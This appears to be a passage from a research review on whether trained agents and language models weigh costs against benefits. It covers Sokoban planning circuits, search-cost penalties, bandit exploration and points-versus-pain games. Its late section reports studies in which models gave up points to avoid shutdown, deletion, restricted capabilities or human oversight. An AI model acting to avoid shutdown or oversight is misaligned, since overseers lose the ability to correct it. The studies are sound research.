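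In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues used a stricter definition of search, which requires an agent to generate several complete or partial plans, predict how each would turn out and choose the one with the highest value. They also saw the network's plans change, but found no sign that it held competing plans at the same time or had a way of choosing between them. They concluded, with low confidence, that it did not search in this sense.

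The researchers had looked directly for the values of plans. Like the trading agents, this agent has a critic, which estimates the total reward to come but does not choose actions. Here the critic is a second output of the same network. A probe with access to the whole board reproduced the critic's estimate almost perfectly. Probes restricted to single squares did less well, and the researchers found no pattern in which these probes read off the values of different plans. They suspected that the whole-board probe was indirectly counting the squares the agent would step on, because this count almost fully determines the expected reward.

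If so, the network contains information about the cost of its current plan. That isn't enough to compare two routes, which would require a value for each and some way for those values to affect the network's choice.

Part of the disagreement is about words. Abandoning a route because a wall blocks it is a form of evaluation, since the network has in effect predicted that the route will fail. But this does not require weighing costs against benefits, because a blocked route has no benefit to weigh. It is harder to say how the network chooses between two routes that both work.

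### How routes compete

In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the connections inside the network that Taufeeque and colleagues had trained earlier. They found that each layer holds 32 maps of the board, many of which stand for movement in one direction. A high number on a square in one of the "right" maps means that the agent will push a box right from there. Some maps cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones, so the network can store plans for two boxes that will cross the same square at different times.

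The network builds a route by marking short segments next to boxes and targets, then extending them one square at a time from both ends until they meet. Connections that continue a segment in a straight line are stronger than those that turn a corner. When a segment runs into a wall, a negative signal spreads back along it and weakens it, which allows another route to grow. In one level, the researchers reversed the negative signal at a wall, and the network planned a route straight through the wall.

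When several directions are active on the same square, each suppresses the others and only the strongest stays active. The researchers built a level with two equally good routes for a box. Both routes appeared in the network's activity at first, and then the slightly more strongly active one suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes remained.

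The network therefore holds competing routes at once and has a mechanism for choosing between them, which the 2024 study failed to find. Taufeeque and colleagues now compare the strength of a route's activity to a value, because this strength spreads along the route and determines whether the route survives. Their later work largely supports the other group's view that the network evaluates alternatives.

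But according to the 2025 study, this "value", the strength of a route, reflects neither the penalty of 0.1 per step nor the length of the route. The network normally prefers short routes without measuring their length. Segments grow at a limited speed, so a short route usually connects a box to its target first, and its activity then suppresses the other routes.

To test whether the network compares route lengths, the researchers made a level with a 7-step route and a 13-step route from a box to the same target. They set the network's memory so that each route was two squares from completion, giving the shorter one no head start. The network completed both and chose the longer one, which had reached the target with stronger activity because of the connections that favour straight lines. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter.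 A network that compared the lengths would have chosen the 7-step route both times.

This result comes from a single handmade level, and the researchers put both partial routes into the network's memory themselves, but it fits what they found in the connections. It also means the network can be sensitive to a route's cost without representing it. In ordinary levels, the time a route takes to form is a good substitute for its length, so the network gets nearly the same result as if it had counted steps.

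The substitute works because every step has the same cost. If some floor squares cost 0.5 to cross and others 0.1, the shortest route would not always have the lowest total cost. Training a network on such levels, with the high-cost squares in a different colour, would better test whether it can learn to represent costs. It could learn to extend routes more slowly across those squares, which would still be a race, but the delay would represent the cost.

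Measuring every route perfectly would still be only part of weighing costs against benefits. Both routes in the test led to the same target, so the benefit was the same and only the cost differed. An agent in Sokoban seldom has to decide whether a goal is worth reaching at all, as the warehouse robot must with a distant shelf. The decision to wait comes closest to this, but neither study reports a signal that compares the cost of a step with the expected improvement in the plan.

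### How complete the explanation is

Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting points and found the same kinds of maps and connections for extending routes in all four. Most also had the pattern of mutual suppression, which appeared in the original network within the first 1% of training.

AI systems have since rediscovered many of the earlier findings. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave AI research agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether networks of this kind form internal plans. Working without web access or the published results, the research agents recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 findings into which Du and Chung had divided the original paper. They did best at finding plans with probes and less well at explaining how the plans form or at changing them, and they did not discover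 that the network works from both ends of a route. The original paper was public, so it might have been in the underlying language models' training data. But other research systems using the same models recovered at most 19% of the findings, so memory alone probably does not explain the result.

Some of the unexplained behaviour involves costs. The agent sometimes shortens its total walk by pushing one box part of the way, moving another and then returning to the first. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot yet explain how it decides when to switch. They also could not interpret 21 of the 96 maps, some of which seem to matter more on difficult levels. These maps could contain a comparison of distances. But moving the agent's starting position by one square sometimes changes which plan it chooses, in ways that do not match the best solution. This looks more like the result of rough rules than of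 an accurate calculation of costs.

### Could the values lie in the options themselves?

Some philosophers would question whether a separate signal for value is the right thing to look for. Before choosing, people have to divide an enormous range of possibilities into a few options, and how they do this can reveal what they care about. Someone who gave up dieting years ago may still sort a menu into light and heavy dishes. They no longer value light dishes more, but the old concern still affects what they order because it determines which options they consider.

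On this view, the division is part of what the person values. The argument requires that the division come at least partly from something other than the person's present rewards, such as habit, language or past commitments. If a designer chose the most useful division for a given reward, the division would reflect only values already in that reward.

The Sokoban network fits the argument surprisingly well. Its preference for short routes lies in the connections that generate routes, not in a score assigned to them afterwards. Its preference for straight lines can override route length, as the 13-step route showed, so the network does not simply copy the reward. The grid layout and the limited speed at which routes grow also come from the network's design, not from the penalty of 0.1. It is therefore reasonable to say that the network favours short routes, even though it has no signal for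 their cost.

That is not an internal comparison of costs and benefits. The warehouse robot that memorised a list of shelves also has a preference built into its options, but it cannot adjust to a new step cost, because the list contains neither the cost nor the benefit. The Sokoban network has a similar limitation when it decides how long to wait. If someone raised the step penalty from 0.1 to 1 after training, without showing it on the screen, the frozen network would keep circling exactly as before. If the new penalty were shown, nothing yet found in the network would connect it to the decision to wait.

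## Language-model agents trained with reward

Unlike most of the agents described so far, which knew nothing when their training began, a language model has learned a great deal before it earns any reward. Developers first train it to predict human-written text, in which people compare prices, list pros and cons and decide that things aren't worth the trouble. If the model later weighs costs against benefits, it may have copied the procedure from people, and reward may only have made it use the procedure more often. Similarly, the letters in Hanna and Corrado's grid helped only an agent that had already learned a meaning for them by imitation.

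In reward training, a language model typically attempts a task several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This process cannot strengthen a way of reasoning that never appears in the attempts.

### What the model must already do

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, 2025) trained two models with about 3 billion parameters each, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to play Countdown. In this puzzle, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The models started with similarly low scores and went through identical training, but Qwen ended up solving about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

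The researchers looked for four habits in the models' written reasoning: checking results, abandoning approaches that fail, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama before any reward training. When Llama was first trained on worked examples of these habits, it matched or exceeded Qwen after the same reward training. Examples padded to the same length with filler left Llama at about 30% to 35%, so extra writing alone did not help. Examples with the right habits but wrong answers worked as well as those with correct answers.

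After Llama had seen examples of all four habits, training with reward increased its checking and backtracking but reduced the other two.

None of these habits amounts to weighing costs against benefits, and the study did not vary any cost. But the same limit should apply to weighing, because reward can strengthen a comparison of costs and benefits only if the model sometimes makes one in its attempts.

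Training can also remove the written signs of a habit. Late in training, Qwen stopped commenting on whether a result was too high or too low and just tried one solution after another until it found the right one. A model that writes nothing about costs may therefore still take them into account.

### Checking a box before choosing it

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested cost weighing directly with a variant of Pandora's box, a problem from economics. One of several closed boxes contains a prize worth 1. At each turn, the agent either commits to a box, which ends the game, or checks whether a box contains the prize. Each check multiplies the eventual prize by a discount $\gamma$, which the agent knows.

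Suppose a prize worth 1 is in one of two boxes, and the likelier box has a 70% chance of containing it. Committing to that box is worth 0.7 on average. Checking either box reveals where the prize is but multiplies its value by $\gamma$, so checking first is worth $\gamma$. The agent should check first if $\gamma$ is 0.8 but commit immediately if it is 0.6.

The paper's main text gives this as a general rule: commit if the likeliest box has a probability above $\gamma$. The rule is correct for two boxes but not for three, because a check that finds an empty box then leaves two possibilities. The appendix gives the correct calculation. If $q$ is the probability of the likeliest box, $S$ the set of boxes still in play and $S'$ the set without that box, the value of the game is

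$$V(S) = \max\{\,q,\ \gamma\,[\,q + (1-q)\,V(S')\,]\,\}$$

The simple rule gives the wrong answer for three boxes with probabilities of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 and a discount of 0.72. Under that rule, the agent should check first, since 0.7 is less than 0.72. But if the first box is empty, the agent needs a second check to be sure of the prize. Checking first is therefore worth 0.72 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.72), or about 0.66, which is less than the 0.7 from committing immediately. With these probabilities, checking is worthwhile only when the discount is above about 0.755. Ding and colleagues scored their agents against the appendix's calculation, so this error does not affect their results.

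Researchers tested Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that can write out its reasoning before acting, on 100 games with three boxes. They varied whether the model knew the probabilities and whether it could reason in writing.

| Knew the probabilities | Reasoned in writing | Games played optimally | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 11% | 0.441 |
| No | Yes | 23% | 0.476 |
| Yes | No | 20% | 0.436 |
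| Yes | Yes | 94% | 0.625 |

Perfect play would have earned 0.649. Supplying the probabilities raised optimal play from 23% to 94% when the model could reason, but this comparison is weak evidence about its ability to weigh costs against benefits. Without the probabilities, nobody could tell which of the three boxes was most likely, so even a perfect reasoner would start with the right one only about a third of the time. In one published example without the probabilities, the model weighed its options sensibly given the information it had. It treated the boxes as equally likely, calculated that an immediate guess was worth 0.33 and a check about 0.13, and guessed.

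The effect of written reasoning is more informative, because the model had the probabilities in both conditions. In one game the three boxes had probabilities of 0.04, 0.68 and 0.28, and each check cut the prize to a fifth of its current value. Without reasoning, the model checked the least likely box and then the most likely one, which reduced the prize to 0.04. With reasoning, it calculated that committing to the most likely box was worth 0.68 and checking first was worth 0.192, and it committed.

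The written comparisons therefore seem to have guided the model's choices, although removing all the reasoning is a cruder test than changing one number in it. Ding and colleagues had not trained the model on this game. They gave the discount only in the prompt, and the model's ability to use it came from earlier training.

### When the model has to judge its own knowledge

Few real tasks come with a list of probabilities. In a second experiment, the same model answered questions about obscure facts, either immediately or after one search. The prompt gave the discount for searching, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.65. Searching for every question raised accuracy from 23% to 58%. At a discount of 0.5, the expected reward for searching is about 0.29 (0.5 × 58%), so the model should search only if its chance of answering correctly without searching is below 29%.

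The model estimated that chance poorly. Its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 62 percentage points on average, mostly because it was too confident. Ding and colleagues used a separate set of questions to correct the confidence figures, which reduced the gap to about 3 points. When they put the corrected figures in the prompt, the model searched much more often when the cost of searching was low than when it was high. Without the corrected figures, it had responded only weakly to the cost, tending to answer if it could produce a plausible name and search if it could not.

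However, the average reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293. As in foraging, agents can become much more sensitive to cost without earning much more reward.

### A habit that ignored the price

The third experiment in *Calibrate-Then-Act* did include reward training. The agent had to write code to answer a question about a data file without knowing the file's format. It could run tests to find out which of three characters separated the columns, which of two quotation marks enclosed the text and whether to skip the first row. Or it could guess the format and run its code right away. The filename gave hints, such as "_eu" for files that probably used semicolons.

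Every test and every run of the code multiplied the final reward by a discount factor. The prompt gave the factors for tests and for runs, so the penalty was in both the prompt and the reward. The researchers set the penalty for running code at half, one, two or four times the penalty for a test, and each training task appeared at all four ratios.

Suppose each test multiplies the reward by 0.8. The agent can run all three tests and then its code, or guess first and run the tests only if the guess fails. If a failed run reveals nothing, guessing first is better when the chance of a correct guess is above 10%, 17%, 27% and 38% at the four penalty levels for code runs, from lowest to highest. An agent that has learned what the filenames mean could guess the whole format correctly about 30% of the time, so it should guess first at the three lower penalties and test first at the highest.

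Ding and colleagues trained two agents with reward, one of which also had estimates of the likely formats in its prompt. The estimates came from a small separate network that they trained to predict the formats from the filename. They also tested both prompts without reward training.

| Agent | Average reward | Tests per task | Code runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.229 | 2.67 | 1.42 |
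| Prompt with estimated probabilities | 0.240 | 2.51 | 1.41 |
| Reward training | 0.259 | 2.13 | 1.39 |
| Reward training with estimated probabilities | 0.268 | 1.98 | 1.46 |

Reward training made the agent more efficient, but the agent always ran a test before its first attempt at code, whatever the penalties for each action. When given the estimated probabilities, the trained agent sometimes attempted code before testing, and it did so less often as the penalty for attempting code increased.

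The agent may have a fixed habit because it lacks knowledge, not because it can't weigh costs against benefits. An agent that learned nothing from the filenames and considered all 12 possible formats equally likely would have about an 8% chance of guessing correctly, so in the example above it should test first at all four prices. The agent and the small network had the same chance to learn what the filenames meant, but the agent had to learn it from reward alone, while the network learned directly from the correct formats.

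Adding the probabilities produces a small gain, which is statistically clear only at the two lowest penalties for trying code. A gain is most expected there, because always testing first is most wasteful at those penalties. But a fixed strategy of using the probabilities and always trying code first did about as well as the adaptive agent at every penalty except the highest. The statistical tests accounted for variation across the 300 test tasks but not across training runs, and all the results come from one 8-billion-parameter model.

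An agent's written comparison of prices can reveal little about how it will act, as two published examples of the trained agents' reasoning show. Both examples are from the highest code price. The agent without the probabilities decided to run tests "to be safe" and did not mention the prices. The agent with the probabilities worked out that one run of the code cost as much as four tests, but both agents then ran the same two tests.

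### Trying unfamiliar options

Trying an unfamiliar option instead of a familiar one also has a cost and a benefit, because it may reduce reward now but provides information that could raise later rewards. Researchers study this trade-off with bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly presses one of several buttons whose average rewards are unknown. The reward already reflects the cost of exploring, because a poor button gives less reward, and the agent has to estimate that cost from its results so far.

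A standard solution, the upper confidence bound (UCB), gives each button a score that adds a bonus for uncertainty to its average payoff:

$$Q_t(a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_t(a)}}$$

Here $Q_t(a)$ is the average payoff of button $a$ so far, $N_t(a)$ is the number of times the agent has pressed it, $t$ is the number of turns and $C$ sets the size of the bonus. The agent presses the button with the highest score.

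Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* that Google's Gemma 2 models explored too little. With ten buttons and 50 turns, the two larger models tried only about 65% of the buttons and the smallest only 40%. The researchers also asked the largest model to calculate the UCB scores and act on them. Its calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. When they did, the model pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best button it had already tried.

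In this case, the stated weighing clearly did not determine the choice. Qwen3-8B, a newer model trained to reason at length, showed no such gap in most of its box games.

Schmied and colleagues trained the smallest Gemma model with reward, which raised the share of buttons it tried by 12 percentage points, to about half. When they added a 1-point bonus for each button the model tried for the first time, the share rose to about 70% and the model lost less reward overall. This further increase came from a designed training signal that rewarded exploration directly, so the model didn't have to discover that exploring was worthwhile.

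Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the opposite effect of reward training in *When Greedy Wins*, where they trained Qwen2.5 models on games with five buttons. Before training, the larger model pressed the button with the highest average payoff so far 65% of the time. After training on the actual payoffs, it did so 92% of the time, and its average reward over 300 turns rose from 0.79 to 1.01.

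The two results are compatible. Before training, the small Gemma model pressed only a few of its buttons, while the Qwen model kept pressing buttons that the evidence so far suggested were poor. Training increased exploration in the Gemma model and reduced it in the Qwen model, and each change earned more reward.

Chen and colleagues warn that their trained agents sometimes permanently stopped choosing the best button. The untrained model never did this in the 64 test games. The agent trained on payoffs had done so by turn 150 in only three games (4.7%), the same rate as UCB. The worst rate, 9.4%, came from an agent rewarded for copying UCB's choices instead of for its payoffs.

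That agent's written reasoning suggests why. The agent nearly always used a formula like UCB's, but replaced the total number of turns with one plus the number of times it had pressed the button it was scoring. Suppose that $C$ is 0.5, as in the study, and the agent has pressed a button twice. In the original formula, the bonus for that button rises from 0.70 at turn 50 to 0.84 at turn 300, so the agent eventually tries it again. In the agent's version, the bonus stays at 0.37 until the agent presses the button again, which it may never do.

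The agents also trained on 50-turn games, and the researchers' example prompt does not include the number of turns remaining. Exploration is worth more in a longer game because the agent has more turns to use what it learns. An agent that had learned how much to explore in a 50-turn game would stop exploring too early in a 300-turn game.

### Charging for searches

According to *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), developers train leading search agents mostly with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This reward doesn't penalize extra searches, so it gives agents no reason to limit them. Admitting ignorance also never earns more reward than guessing.

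*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) describes the behaviour one would expect from such a reward, although other parts of the models' training may also contribute. Access to search improved accuracy on answerable questions by 24% on average, but made the models 12.8% worse at declining questions that had no answer. Models often searched repeatedly for answers that did not exist. When they reasoned at greater length, they used more tokens (pieces of text) per correct answer. The models weighed costs poorly by the user's standards, but they may never have faced those costs in training.

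Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025), in *Pay-Per-Search Models Are Abstention Models*, put the cost of searching into the reward. In one version, a correct answer earns

$$\lambda^{m-n}$$

where $m$ is the number of searches in the attempt and $n$ is the smallest number in any correct attempt at the same question. With $\lambda = 0.5$, one search halves the reward if another attempt succeeded without searching, but costs nothing if every correct attempt needed a search. By comparing the attempts, the training program works out which searches were unnecessary.

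In theory, this should teach a model to search only when necessary, but Gul and colleagues found that models often settled into always or never searching, or failed to learn to use the search tool well. They therefore first trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on examples with a random number of searches, from zero to two. The examples did not show when searching was worthwhile, and about a third of them had wrong answers. As with Llama in Countdown, varied behaviour in the examples mattered more than correct answers.

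Even after this preparation, the model still searched once for every question in one set of general-knowledge questions when the penalty was mild. With the strictest penalty, it searched for about 64% of them. Its accuracy was 56%, close to the 57% of a model that had no penalty and always searched. When the researchers removed the search tool and counted any attempt to search as "I don't know", the model was about as good at declining questions as models trained specifically to decline. It had evidently learned something about which questions it could answer without searching. But the penalty for searching was fixed during training, so the results don't show whether the model could adjust to a new one.

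Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Any Budget*, set a search limit in the prompt and reward the agent for using fewer searches. A correct answer earns a bonus that depends partly on the share of the budget left over, so the agent has a reason to save searches even within its limit. Each search matters more when the budget is small, since one search uses up a fifth of a budget of five but half of a budget of two. The bonus is smaller for questions the model often gets wrong, where finding the answer matters more than saving searches.

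Early in training, the prompt also told the agent to consider whether it had enough information and whether another search was worthwhile given the remaining budget. The researchers later removed these instructions. Agents trained this way then did better than agents that had never received the instructions, so they seem to have learned to weigh costs against benefits without being told to.

The researchers trained the agents with budgets of one to five searches and tested them with up to eight. On one set of multi-step questions, accuracy rose from about 40% with five searches to 42% with eight, while the best comparison model levelled off at around 37%. The agents could therefore use a larger budget than any they had trained with, but this doesn't establish that they weighed the cost of each search against its benefit, because an agent that searched until it reached a confident answer would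 also do better with a larger budget.

### Learning when to reason

*Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) teaches a language model to shorten its reasoning by including the length of that reasoning in the reward. A study from October 2026 left the cost out of both the prompt and the reward.

*When Should Agents Think?* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that take many actions in a row, for example to shop on a simulated website. Such agents usually write out reasoning before every action, although a plan made at one step may be enough for several more. The paper's method, RACE, finds reasoning that an agent could have skipped. It takes a completed task, deletes the reasoning before one action and calculates how much less likely the model would be to take that action and each later one. If none of them becomes much less likely, RACE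 treats the reasoning as unnecessary and moves on to the next step.

RACE first trains the agent on examples with the unnecessary reasoning removed. It then rewards the agent for succeeding at the task. During this second stage, a separate training signal teaches the agent to end its reasoning immediately at steps where RACE found that successful attempts did not need it, and RACE gives the unnecessary reasoning no credit for the success.

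The researchers used RACE to train Qwen3.5-9B on four kinds of task. Compared with ordinary training on examples and then reward, RACE reduced the amount of reasoning by 32% in simulated science experiments and by 80% in web shopping, with similar success rates. The reductions on the other two kinds of task were 46% and 62%.

The agent learned when to reason, but much of the weighing was built into the method, which checked whether each piece of reasoning affected later actions. The designers also chose how large a drop in likelihood to tolerate, and so how much risk of a different action to accept for shorter reasoning. The trained agent could follow learned cues about when to stop reasoning without estimating what more reasoning would be worth.

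The studies differ in where the cost entered and in what else the researchers supplied.

| Study | What was costly | Where the cost entered | Additional help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, boxes | Checking a box | Prompt | Probabilities |
| Ding and colleagues, files | Running tests and code | Prompt and reward | Estimated probabilities, for some agents |
| Schmied and colleagues | Pressing poor buttons | Reward | Bonus for untried buttons, for some agents |
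| Chen and colleagues | Pressing poor buttons | Reward | Reward for copying UCB, for some agents |
| Gul and colleagues | Searching | Reward | Examples with varied numbers of searches |
| Sun and colleagues | Searching | Reward, with a limit in the prompt | Temporary instructions to weigh each search |
| Cheng and colleagues | Reasoning | Designed training signal | Examples without unnecessary reasoning |

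Only the file-reading experiment trained agents with reward while showing them a varying price. In that experiment, the agent with no additional help was the one that always tested first.

### Newer and larger models

The models that these researchers trained with reward had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, so the leading models of late 2026 may not share their failures. Cheng and colleagues also tested several larger models without training them. On tasks that involve operating everyday apps, GPT-5.5 succeeded 91% of the time with about 1,000 tokens of reasoning per task, while the 9-billion-parameter model trained with RACE succeeded 65% of the time with 1,900. However, the researchers did not vary the cost of reasoning to see whether GPT-5.5 would change how much it reasoned.

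*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (October 2026) tested eight recent models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science that they could decline to answer. When the correct answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never declined, the Claude models declined between 36% and 49% of the time, and ChatGPT Astra declined 63% of the time. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised the rate of declining by only about 5 percentage points on average.

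Such large differences could mean that some models judge their own knowledge badly. They could also mean that the models treat a wrong answer as more or less costly, which the study cannot reveal because it did not vary that cost. A simple extension would state a penalty in the prompt. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $k$ points and declining earns nothing, a model with probability $p$ of being right should answer only when

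$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and if the penalty is 4 points, only when it is more than 80% sure. Asking one frozen model the same questions at several penalties would show how often it answers at each, which would give a cost curve like the ones Mao and colleagues drew for helping across a desert.

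## Language models choosing between points and described pain or pleasure

*Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) describes a game, presented to language models in a prompt, in which the move that earns the most points is said to come with pain. The researchers wanted a test relevant to sentience that didn't rely on models' self-reports, and they adapted it from experiments on trade-offs in animals.

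The model picks 1, 2 or 3 and earns that many points, with the stated goal of earning as many as possible. In the first version, it is told that picking 3 also brings "a momentary feeling of pain". The intensity of the pain is given either as a number from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst imaginable, or in eight verbal steps from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". In the second version, 3 has no drawback and 2 brings pleasure of varying intensity. In both versions, the model has to give up one point to avoid the pain or get the pleasure. Picking 1 never makes sense, because 2 earns more points and is also painless.

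Keeling and colleagues ran every prompt 50 times on each of nine models. They asked the models to answer with a single digit, so there was little written reasoning to examine. When the prompt mentioned neither pain nor pleasure, all nine models picked 3 every time.

### What a switch would show

Suppose a model picks 3 when the pain is 4 or less and 2 when it is 5 or more. Its choices then imply that one point is worth between a pain of 4 and a pain of 5. The prompt does not give this exchange rate, and the model's trainers probably did not choose it. A switch would therefore be evidence of cost sensitivity at a rate that emerged from training. It could not show that the trade-off is near-optimal, because nobody can calculate how many points a pain of 5 is worth.

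A model that always picks 2 might still be weighing points against pain, if even the mildest pain outweighs a point. A model that switches might be following a rule that doesn't depend on the points, such as "avoid severe pain". The game can't distinguish these possibilities because picking 3 always earns just one extra point. If picking 3 earned 300 points instead, a model that weighed points against pain should accept more pain.

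To locate the switch, the researchers fitted a curve to each model's choices:

$$P(3) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1 x)}}$$

Here $x$ is the intensity of the pain or pleasure, and $P(3)$ is the probability of picking 3. The probability passes 50% at an intensity of $-\beta_0/\beta_1$.

### Which models switched

Four of the nine models switched in at least one version of the game, but only Cohere's Command R+ switched in all four versions. In the table, "gradual" means a model gave up the point more often as the intensity rose, without a clear switch.

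| Model | Pain in numbers | Pain in words | Pleasure in numbers | Pleasure in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | Switched | Switched, but went back at "excruciating" | Switched | Switched |
| GPT-4o | Switched | Gradual | Switched | Switched, but was evenly split at "exhilarating" |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Switched | Switched | Took the points | Took the points |
| GPT-4o mini | Mostly avoided pain | Avoided pain | Gradual | Switched |
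| Llama 3.1 405B | Gradual | Took the points | Gradual | Took the points |
| Claude 3 Opus | Avoided pain | Avoided pain or refused to play | Gradual | Gradual, with many refusals |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 | Avoided pain | Avoided pain | Took the points | Took the points |

The ninth model, the small Llama 3.1 8B, often picked 1, so it may not have understood the game once pain or pleasure was involved.

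Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded most sharply to increasing pain. Each extra unit of pain on the number scale multiplied its odds of picking 3 by 0.06, compared with 0.42 for Llama 3.1 405B. The choices of Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 did not change with intensity. Both models gave up a point to avoid even the mildest pain but never gave one up for even the greatest pleasure.

Some models seem to have misread the verbal scale. Claude 3 Opus refused to play in over three quarters of the runs with "extremely intense" pain, but in only 8% of those with "excruciating" pain, which was meant to be worse. In the other 92% it picked 1, which gave up a further point with no benefit. Command R+ chose the pleasure option more often when the pleasure was "extremely mild" than when it was "mild", perhaps because of the word "extremely".

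Keeling and colleagues suggest that safety training led some models to avoid pain at every intensity, and that training to be helpful led some to always take the points over pleasure. When Claude 3 Opus refused, for example, it sometimes said that it would not encourage self-harm. If so, the later stages of training hid a trade-off that the models could otherwise have made. The researchers did not test this explanation, and all nine models are now at least two years old.

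### Shutdown, deletion and free time

A model might react to the word "pain" regardless of how much pain is described. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) kept the game but replaced pain and pleasure with outcomes that could actually happen to an AI system. In five versions, picking 3 brought a penalty, which was reduced computing power, restricted capabilities, shutdown, human oversight or a chance of deletion. In a sixth, picking 2 brought free time. The researchers tested eight models on each outcome at 11 levels, from 0 to 10, with 50 runs per level, for a total of 550 runs per model and outcome.

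The level of the outcome had a statistically significant effect on choices in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and outcome. But the researchers classed only five of the 48 as coherent trade-offs, 17 as weak trade-offs and 26 as no trade-off. One of the five was gradual, with Gemini 2.5 Pro becoming steadily less willing to pick 3 as the restriction on its capabilities grew. The other four were abrupt switches, three of which involved deletion.

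The count of five is probably too low. To qualify, a model had to shift its choices in the same direction, or keep them level, at every step from 0 to 10. If the true chance of picking 3 fell from 55% to 50% between two levels, 50 runs at each would still show a rise more than a quarter of the time, which would disqualify the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from always picking 3 to never picking it as the restriction on its capabilities increased, yet the researchers classed this as weak because the decline was uneven.

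Some of the five are also doubtful examples of weighing. Claude Opus 4.1 picked 3 every time when there was no chance of deletion and never when the chance was 10% or more, which fits a rule of never risking deletion equally well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted chances of up to 40% and refused at 50% and above. This looks more like a trade-off, but a model following a crude rule might also switch at the middle of the scale.

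The level of 0 was a useful check, because a model that understood the prompt should then have picked 3. GPT-4o failed it in two versions. For shutdown, its fitted curve has a slope of −0.40 and crosses 50% at −5.56, which gives

$$P(3) = \frac{1}{1+e^{0.40\times 5.56}} \approx 0.10$$

at level 0. According to the curve, GPT-4o would give up a point about 90% of the time to avoid a shutdown lasting no time at all. The result for free time is almost the same. In these two versions, GPT-4o's choices depended mainly on the outcome that the prompt mentioned and much less on its size.

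Mikaelson and colleagues also tested whether models avoided shutdown or deletion only to protect their chances of earning points later. They told the models that this was the final round, which should have removed that motive. Gemini 2.5 Pro's behavior hardly changed, while GPT-4o became more averse to oversight, which the motive can't explain. The researchers saw partial support for this explanation in GPT-5, whose response to restricted capabilities was no longer statistically significant. But GPT-5's slope barely moved, from −0.20 to −0.16, and the smaller sample in this test, 10 runs per level instead of 50, is enough to explain the loss of significance.

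### Looking for the described pain inside a model

Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, examined the first 16 of the 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B-it, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google, as it processed Keeling and colleagues' prompts. Probes distinguished pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly, starting in the earliest layers. This is not surprising, since the prompts contain the words "pain" and "pleasure", and even a simple word count could partly distinguish them.

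Other probes recovered the stated intensity. At the end of the prompt, the best one accounted for 80% of the variation in the pain level. However, Bianco and Shiller scored the probes on the same prompts they used to fit them, with only ten numbered levels, so the real accuracy may be lower.

The network represented the intensity of the pain or pleasure, but its choices did not depend on that intensity, so the researchers had no graded trade-off to trace. When the prompt gave the pain as a number, the model never picked 3 in 498 valid answers, even at a pain of 1. When the prompt described the pain in words, it picked 3 in two of 399. With pleasure, it nearly always picked 2 if the intensity was a number and nearly always picked 3 if it was a word.

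They tested whether changing the model's internal activity would change its choice. They measured its preference for 2 over 3 as the difference between the scores it gave the two digits. This difference averaged 1.25, which corresponds to a 78% chance of picking 2 if those are the only options. They then took the difference between the model's average activity on pleasure prompts and on pain prompts, and added it to the activity in layer 15 at various strengths.

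| Change to the activity in layer 15 | Preference for 2 over 3 | Equivalent chance of picking 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 78% |
| Strongest push towards pleasure | 2.19 | 90% |
| Strongest push towards pain | −0.31 | 42% |
| Pain–pleasure difference removed | 1.13 | 76% |
| Activity replaced with the average for pain or pleasure | 1.25 | 78% |

Small pushes had almost no effect, and large ones can put a network into states that never occur naturally. In layer 13, the same pushes had the opposite effect. Bianco and Shiller conclude that the choice depends on many parts of the network.

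Pushing layer 15 towards pain also made the model less likely to pick 2. In this game, the pain comes with 3, so worse pain is a reason to pick 2, and the push did not act like an increase in that pain. A better test would use an open model that does switch at a threshold, find how its activity differs between mild and severe pain, and add that difference to see whether the threshold moves.

Even a representation specific to pain may not act as a cost. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) found a pattern that distinguished pain from fear, sadness and other controls in all 25 models they examined. When they added this pattern to the activity of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, it chose a button that relieved its pain over one that did nothing only 56% of the time, compared with 86% without the pattern. It also often chose to delete the user's photos when the alternative was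 harmless. When asked which button was better and which was worse, it often named the harmful one both times. The pattern evidently disrupted the model's choices instead of adding a cost for it to weigh.

### Words about pain are not reward

The agents in the foraging and Sokoban experiments had lost reward through delay or step penalties many times before their tests. In the points game, the points do not count towards any reward, the pain exists only as words, and the model's parameters are frozen. A model that avoids a pain of 7 has not learned to do so by experiencing it, but it could have copied the trade-off from people's writing about pain. Keeling and colleagues accept that this could explain their results.

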